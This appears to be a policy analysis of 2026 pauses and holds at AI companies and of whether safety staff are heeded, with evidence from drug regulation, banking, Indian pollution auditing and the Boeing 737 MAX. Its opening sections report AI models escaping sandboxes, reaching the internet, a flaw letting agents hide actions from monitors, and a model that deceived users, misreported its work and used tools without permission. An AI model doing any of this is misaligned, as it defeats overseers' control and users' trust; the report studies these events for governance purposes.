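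The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and covered training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI reported no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

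These findings suggest that the pause was useful. OpenAI had already spent the summer strengthening its research environment, but its agents still escaped it. A company that wanted only to look cautious could have paused for 11 days without searching this hard or disclosing the results.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in its internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own claim that it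 was safe to restart.

OpenAI writes that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a figure on this. Its annual revenue is a poor guide to the cost, because customers could keep using existing models while training stopped. The delay matters more than the money. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. Losing that much time hurts a company in a close race but is unlikely to decide the race.

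### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at complex tasks done without human help. It was also more deceptive and did not always report accurately what it had done. It sometimes continued tasks without permission, using outside tools and services even when this could be dangerous. These details come from *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. Jain said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to avoid work, but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorised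 limits and telling users what it had done.

OpenAI probably could have released the model without breaking its published Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement rather than dishonesty towards users. The company seems to have applied an internal standard that it had not publicly promised to enforce.

The timing was awkward. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, and gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. In other ways the harm to OpenAI was limited, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and already had a strong product to sell. It also planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model.

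Commercial interests alone could also explain this case. Customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts will notice if it ignores their instructions and lies about what it did. After a summer of break-ins, another incident would have brought more lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI would have borne a large share of the harm, so it might have held the model back even if nobody had the power to veto its release.

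OpenAI has since released other dangerous capabilities. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that it built to find and exploit security flaws and rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work. The framework allows this if the safeguards are sufficient. GPT-6.1 was still on hold on 18 November, when OpenAI cited the hold as an example of its caution.

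### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's most informative hold, the month-long freeze on its training environments in April 2026, attracted no attention at the time. The company did not publicly describe the freeze, or its reassignment of about 150 engineers that spring, until the end of August.

Nobody outside the company knew about the freeze, so the company could not have expected immediate praise for it. Customers also had not seen a specific failure that the company needed to fix. The freeze is therefore better evidence of internal motivation than a pause announced after a scandal. It still had a commercial benefit, because flawed training environments can teach a model to cheat at its tasks, which makes the model a worse product. The engineers' new work on reliability would have pleased customers too.

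On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly announced another delay, postponing work on the company's next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. More detailed reports describe a delay from November to January in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. If those reports are right, the delay does not by itself prevent Anthropic from selling models it has already trained.

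Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for protecting and aligning the next generation of models. He said no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

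Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic has given up about half of it, which is a real sacrifice. In February, the company had argued that it should not have to promise this kind of pause. The delay supports its claim that a flexible policy can still lead to a pause.

But the announcement also benefited Anthropic. Amodei made it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also calls for laws on frontier AI, and a company that has just slowed down is more persuasive when it asks for rules that would slow its competitors. HuffPost Greece relays a report that Anthropic's recently listed shares rose 8%. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Anthropic also set the new standard itself and can decide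 when it has met it, so the delay is weak evidence of what would happen if Amodei wanted to go ahead and someone else at the company objected.

People who look at Anthropic's whole record disagree about how to judge it. In October, Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised the company for dropping its pause commitment and spending heavily on automating AI research. He also objected that it had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

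There is less evidence about Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was suggesting at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself.

### Who made the companies stop?

The table compares the main holds at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. "Not public" means the company has not identified who made the decision.

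| Hold | Written rule behind it | Earlier harm to outsiders | Who decided | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic freezes training environments, April | None known | None known at the time | Not public | About a month |
| Anthropic reassigns engineers, April | None known | None known at the time | Security team led the effort | About 150 engineers |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Partly, the Critical threshold | Hugging Face breach | Not public | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
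| OpenAI delays Astra, August | Critical threshold | Hugging Face breach, by other models | Not public | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | None known | Earlier break-ins | Not public | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1, September | Internal release standard | Earlier break-ins, by other models | Not public; head of safety explained it | An October launch |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training, November | Standard it had just raised | Earlier break-ins | Announced by chief executive | At least six weeks and over 100 staff |

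Most of these holds came after AI agents had already attacked outsiders. That fits the financial explanation, since a public breach raises the expected cost of the next one. The April freeze is the clearest exception. A published capability threshold clearly played a part only in the Astra case, where it served more as a reason to add safeguards quickly than as a long-term barrier.

No safety officer, committee or board in these cases is known to have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. The people in charge may have agreed each time that stopping was sensible. The holds are therefore fairly good evidence that leaders will accept delays of a few weeks, but almost no evidence that anyone else could force a delay on them. They are also little evidence of how leaders would treat a six-month delay, which could push a company out of the group of leading developers.

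### Scoring the promises

Individual cases of broken promises or expensive sacrifices can mislead, because critics and companies each pick the ones that support their side. Researchers have tried to avoid this bias by grading many companies against the same list. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had signed voluntary commitments from 2023 onwards. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

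OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the measures in their rubric. The company may still have protected its weights, since companies have some reason to keep security arrangements secret. Scores based on public documents can also be too high. A company that published an excellent testing policy but skipped half the tests would score better than one that tested every model thoroughly and published nothing.

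The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader scorecard called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, information sharing and governance, and a panel of outside experts used the evidence to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

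The grades partly reflect what the experts think a responsible company should do, so a company can keep every promise and still get a D for promising too little. The index also relies mostly on published material and companies' answers to a survey. The two companies with the best grades both had models break into outside organisations the following year, so a good grade didn't guarantee that a company's containment worked. This doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong, because models from Google and Meta also broke into outside organisations, and companies that disclose more incidents can look worse than companies that hide them.

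Promises are easier to check when they include a date and a measurable result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method, by 1 January 2027, for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

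Anthropic kept that commitment early, and a sceptic with access to the results could check it. But Anthropic graded itself, and a goal of doing useful research is much easier to meet than a promise to stop selling or training a model. A scorecard that weighted the two equally would make the company look more reliable than it is under pressure. A better score would give more weight to promises that became expensive and use internal records to check whether the company kept them. Outsiders do not yet have enough access to those records to calculate such a score.

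## What do staff who work on safety say decides whether they are heeded?

Staff who work on AI ethics and safety mostly say that managers listen to them because of their own seniority and personal contacts, and only occasionally because a rule requires it. The most detailed accounts come from two interview studies of "responsible AI" staff, who look for problems such as racial bias in their employers' products. Both studies predate the first frontier safety framework, which Anthropic published, so they are better evidence about technology companies in general than about today's frontier developers.

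Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, finding participants through recommendations from earlier ones. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at large companies. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since the most frightened employees probably did not take part, but people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk.

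### Persuasion without power

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed found most engineers friendly and willing to help. They ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because product managers controlled the time and money. Morgan (a pseudonym), a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would let the ethics team get "in the way of somebody's product launch".

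Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. A change that might have taken a day at the design stage could then delay the release by weeks. Managers may therefore reject a reasonable objection just because it came late, even though the product team chose when to ask.

Ethics staff could not require changes, so they learned to persuade. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence in a team before he presented his results. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. These tactics suit problems that could hurt the product or the company's reputation, but help much less with risks to outsiders.

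Both studies also describe companies rewarding what they can count. Staff built their careers on launches and on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and Rakova and colleagues' volunteers had trouble fitting their ethics work into performance reviews. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study worked on whether a company should add friction to its AI products to reduce harm. To persuade managers, his team needed concrete evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone, but he never saw any such evidence.

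This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measurable and unmeasurable work predicts. It also shows that the burden of proof was on the objector, since the product could go ahead unless there was strong evidence against it. OpenAI's August 2026 rule for serious security alerts instead puts that burden on whoever wants to continue. Neither interview study compared teams that rewarded launches with teams that didn't, so the interviews are good evidence that staff believe rewards matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter.

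Another problem was reorganisation, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months. A reviewer who is heard only because of a sympathetic manager may be ignored when that manager is replaced, while a change of boss matters less to a reviewer with a written veto. Frontier developers reorganise too, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness team.

Managers might give a different account. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He may have been right about most launches, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a product team can bypass a review without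 hostility, because its members don't know the reviewers exist.

A few interviewees worked at companies where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups went further and recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, a veto that no one could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend and had just heard the study's early findings presented, so their agreement adds little independent support. None of them had tested whether such a veto would work.

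### The price of objecting

Staff who object can also put themselves at risk. Dave, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that he would one day discover a problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. A former employee of another large company said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

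Departing OpenAI employees also faced a direct financial threat. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* cites a May 2024 Vox investigation, which found that they had to sign a strict non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had taken it out of its recent exit documents. The Information reports that the company has since removed it.

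These terms put pressure on former employees, who otherwise had the least to fear. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested shares and is sure to lose them if she criticises the company. If she thinks her criticism has a 5% chance of changing a dangerous decision, speaking out is worthwhile only if she values that change at more than $40 million. Many people who care about safety would keep quiet, so the silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

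Current staff can also lose influence by speaking publicly. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after consulting more than 200 experts, including employees of leading AI companies. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their say in later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Staying quiet can therefore be a sincere attempt to reduce the risk from AI. It also helps people keep well-paid jobs, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

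In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" open letter. They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, to support an anonymous way of alerting regulators and the public, to allow open criticism, and to stop using agreements that prevent staff from speaking out. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

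The four demands would have made a warning riskier for the company to ignore, because the employee could have taken it outside the company, but none would have let an employee stop a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced whistleblower policies, although The Information reports that both have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections.

### What makes a company listen

Staff also have some bargaining power. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure on these companies has worked remarkably well relative to the effort it has taken. He thinks this is partly because many employees want to do the right thing and partly because companies are afraid of losing them.

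In the earlier release example, the company gained $20 million by shipping early. If each engineer who resigned in protest cost $3 million to replace, it would take seven resignations to change the decision. By this reasoning, companies are more likely to listen when valuable employees object together. Wiblin is calling for more of this pressure, so he has a reason to say it has worked well. Staff can use the same power against a safety control, as OpenAI's employees did when they helped reverse Altman's dismissal.

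People who resign give up some of this power, which makes their departure a more credible signal. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argues that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world to work on the dangers of advanced AI, so safety researchers who believed in those dangers would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned their work. He considers whether they left because their team was obsolete, but thinks its leaders could easily have moved to other well-paid research at OpenAI.

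Salib makes a good case that the researchers were sincere. His conclusion about OpenAI is weaker, because people also resign when they have personal conflicts or think they can do more good elsewhere.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and called for a change in culture as well as new rules. His job gave him a close view of how OpenAI presented its test results, so his criticism deserves more weight than a general complaint from someone further from that work.

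*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, describes how culture can let a junior pilot override a senior one. But even with a better culture, whether safety work changes a system depends on the authority, incentives and decision-making around it.

### The testimony of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) later put the number at more than 1,300. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Signing it was therefore probably safe, at least for OpenAI's staff. The petition is strong evidence that many employees were worried about the pace of development, but it is little evidence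 of whether managers listen when someone objects to a particular launch.

The same distinction applies to two warnings from Anthropic staff in September. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed without resigning. A senior employee there can evidently talk about extinction in public, but opposing a product with a launch date and expected revenue may be harder.

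Staff with direct knowledge of the risks at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that executives would choose profit over safety, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. The article contains the most direct recent testimony about executives and draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

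OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited its delay to pre-training. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Mills does not name the employees or include a response from executives to the specific claim about profits.

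With that many sources, we can fairly safely conclude that the debate is real and serious, but it is much less clear how many employees are on each side. If the two companies had 5,000 staff in total, 25 people would be half a percent. If only 200 people had worked closely with the unreleased models, the same 25 could be one in eight. Some of Mills's sources were also outside the companies. The claim about profits is a prediction, because the models were still unreleased and executives had not yet overruled anyone by releasing them.

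The witnesses also disagree about why executives might ignore a warning. Several of Mills's sources thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Coxon, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), wrote that many executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Both accounts could be true, of different executives. Better briefings might change the decisions of those who are out of touch. Competition and money are the more likely reasons that executives who are already afraid carry on anyway, and another briefing would do little to change that.

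Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and had recorded 22 interviews in all, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says the sample is not representative and has too many people from safety teams.

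A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, from December 2024, gives some perspective. Its 1,489 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and an average of 18%. Nanda's minimum matches the median, but Irving's figure is far above both. (Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so its sample may be skewed too.)

The videos are more useful for showing why some people stay and others leave. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, the only participant from Anthropic, left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If others choose the same way, current staff will tend to overstate safety workers' influence and former staff to understate it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her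 because the company pays her.

### Were the ignored objections right?

An employee can prove that a manager ignored a warning without proving that the warning was correct. The two OpenAI employees whose emails The New York Times saw are unusual, because the emails confirm that they gave a warning and a serious incident followed. Most employees who object have neither a record of their warning nor a later incident to support it.

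Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 100 objections, ten of which identify a serious problem. Managers at each company act on 20 and reject the other 80. The first company chooses well and catches eight of the ten problems, while the second chooses at random and catches about two. A researcher who interviewed the staff whose objections were rejected would hear much the same complaints at both companies, even though the second missed about four times as many serious problems.

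Waiting to see what happens only partly shows whether a warning was right. If a tester warns that a release has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and her estimate is correct, there will still be no serious harm nine times out of ten. When none occurs, managers may trust her less next time. It would take many such warnings to find out whether she or the managers judged the risk better.

Larger surveys could at least establish how common these experiences are. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed an anonymous survey for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. To judge whether companies ignore objections that prove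 correct, researchers would also need dated records of each concern, including those that managers accepted, and of what later testing found.

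## What has been measured in aviation, medicine, banking and other industries?

Older industries keep much better records than AI companies do. Drug regulators log the date of every approval and later safety warning, and American employers report workplace injuries, so researchers can check whether decisions made under pressure turned out worse. Most of these studies find only that pressure and harm occur together, and something else could be causing both. The exception is an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

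| Subject | Comparison | Result | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug reviews | Approvals just before a deadline against other approvals | More safety warnings and withdrawals | Correlational and disputed |
| US and EU drug reviews | December approvals against the rest of the year | About 20% more reported adverse effects | Correlational |
| US workplaces | Firms that just met profit forecasts against firms that missed or easily beat them | About 12% more injuries | Correlational |
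| US banks | Strong risk departments against weak ones | Lower risk of extreme losses | Correlational |
| Indian factories | Independent, checked auditors against auditors the factory chose and paid | 80% fewer false passes, and less pollution | Causal |

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return it had to review nine in ten applications on time. Urgent "priority" drugs had a deadline of six months. Other drugs had 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

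*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) shows that the deadlines affected when reviewers made their decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. For other drugs, the surge in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did. It is hard to explain this by anything except the deadline.

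It is much less certain that the hurried decisions were worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted withdrawals and "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

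Those percentages are about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, though he said the FDA had missed many too. With so few cases, a handful of corrections was enough to cut the ratio between the groups from almost 5 down to 3.

Carpenter and his later co-authors then studied drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. (If an ordinary drug had a 5% chance of a warning, one of these drugs would have a chance of about 15%.) They suspect that the review suffered most in its last stage, when staff settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the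 drug's risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject this result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that Carpenter and colleagues left out obvious confounding variables and used data with clear errors. In their own analysis, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in defending the agency but also good access to its records. In a later paper, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller, Nardinelli and colleagues concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee these problems from the data they have. If so, another month of review would often make no difference.

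A separate team did find that drugs approved near a deadline had significantly more safety problems. Its study, described in Brennan (2017), *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, followed 222 drugs, approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The team counted 123 problems, including official safety notices, so its result depends less on a few disputed warnings. But Carpenter had studied many of the same drugs, so this is only a partly independent check.

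*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including Nardinelli, who also worked on the previous study, addressed a different question and found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings after the 1992 law. Both findings could be right, because the law funded more reviewers as well as setting deadlines. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 staff in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. More staff may have improved the average review while the deadline made some of the late ones worse.

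I would not take the threefold difference at face value, but more than one team has now found the link, and a modest effect seems likely.

### Hurrying without a formal deadline

People also rush when no rule tells them to. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% in a sample from Europe and Asia, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an official quota would have produced a rush then. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers wanted to finish their pending work.

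Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was larger in years when more approvals fell in December. The American result held when adjusted for market size, which matters because drugs taken by more people collect more reports. December's drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for the end of the year.

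Faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner. Cohen and colleagues could not measure that benefit, so they don't claim that the December rush was harmful overall. Their finding is a reason to doubt that removing launch bonuses would be enough to prevent rushed testing at AI companies, since a testing team might still hurry to finish before a holiday or a developer conference.

### Profit forecasts and injuries at work

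Stock market analysts publish forecasts of a company's profits, and managers dislike falling just short of them. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at firms that met or just beat their forecast with rates at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. According to OHS Insider, the data covered 2002 to 2011, and about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat their forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is four to five more injured workers per thousand.

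Firms that missed their forecasts were presumably under financial strain too, so strain alone doesn't easily explain the difference. The firms that narrowly met their forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers were looking for a little more profit. But firms weren't assigned to these groups at random, and managers who push hard for profit may run more dangerous workplaces all year, whatever the forecast.

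In their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers may not realise that raising output can cause injuries. If so, a target can reduce safety without anyone deciding to sacrifice safety to meet it.

Financial analysts may protect workers too. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to a union. Managers also discuss safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts are listening. Investors' attention could therefore lead an AI company to follow its safety controls or to neglect them, depending on whether they ask about the last security breach or the release date.

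### Banks with powerful risk officers

The best-known study of internal authority, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), examined American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. It measured the strength and independence of risk departments at the 74 largest listed banking groups, using an index that includes whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's.

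Banks that scored well on risk controls in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extends the analysis to 1995–2010 and finds that banks with a higher score in one year had a lower risk of extreme losses afterwards. They also earned a higher return on their assets, so their caution does not seem to have cost them much over the whole period.

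A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans, so the officer may not have prevented anything. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by adjusting for corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and by comparing each bank with itself over time. The comparison over time removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but it can't fully remove the effect of a new chief executive who is more careful and strengthens the risk department at the same time. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) describes this as a general problem in the research, since a bank's wider governance seems to determine how strong its risk department is.

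An AI company might therefore gain little from copying a careful competitor's job titles. The study is still evidence that internal risk staff can have an effect.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

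Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four changes:

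- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. The new system made a false pass 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

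The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, which included closing a plant and disconnecting its water and electricity.

Random assignment makes this the only clearly causal result here on what happens when inspectors become more independent. But the researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much came from independence and how much from checks or pay. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The repeat measurements also look powerful. If an auditor falsifies readings at ten plants and each has a 20% chance of a check, the chance that at least one is caught is

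1 − 0.8¹⁰,

or about 89%.

### Boeing's inspectors on Boeing's payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from one sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. These "authorized representatives" act for the FAA when they check an aircraft, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. In 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its own representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The US House transport committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower and described it in its final report on the MAX in September 2020.

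The survey measures what people felt, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The committee also had more specific evidence, including a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Some authorized representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

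Boeing also had a financial reason to make the aircraft seem familiar. It was losing orders to a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Drawing attention to powerful new software would have made that training more likely.

The MAX case suggests that delegating safety checks to a manufacturer's employees becomes dangerous when the manufacturer can punish them. Delegation alone did not cause the MAX's failures. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became far safer, and it does not have enough specialists to check everything itself.

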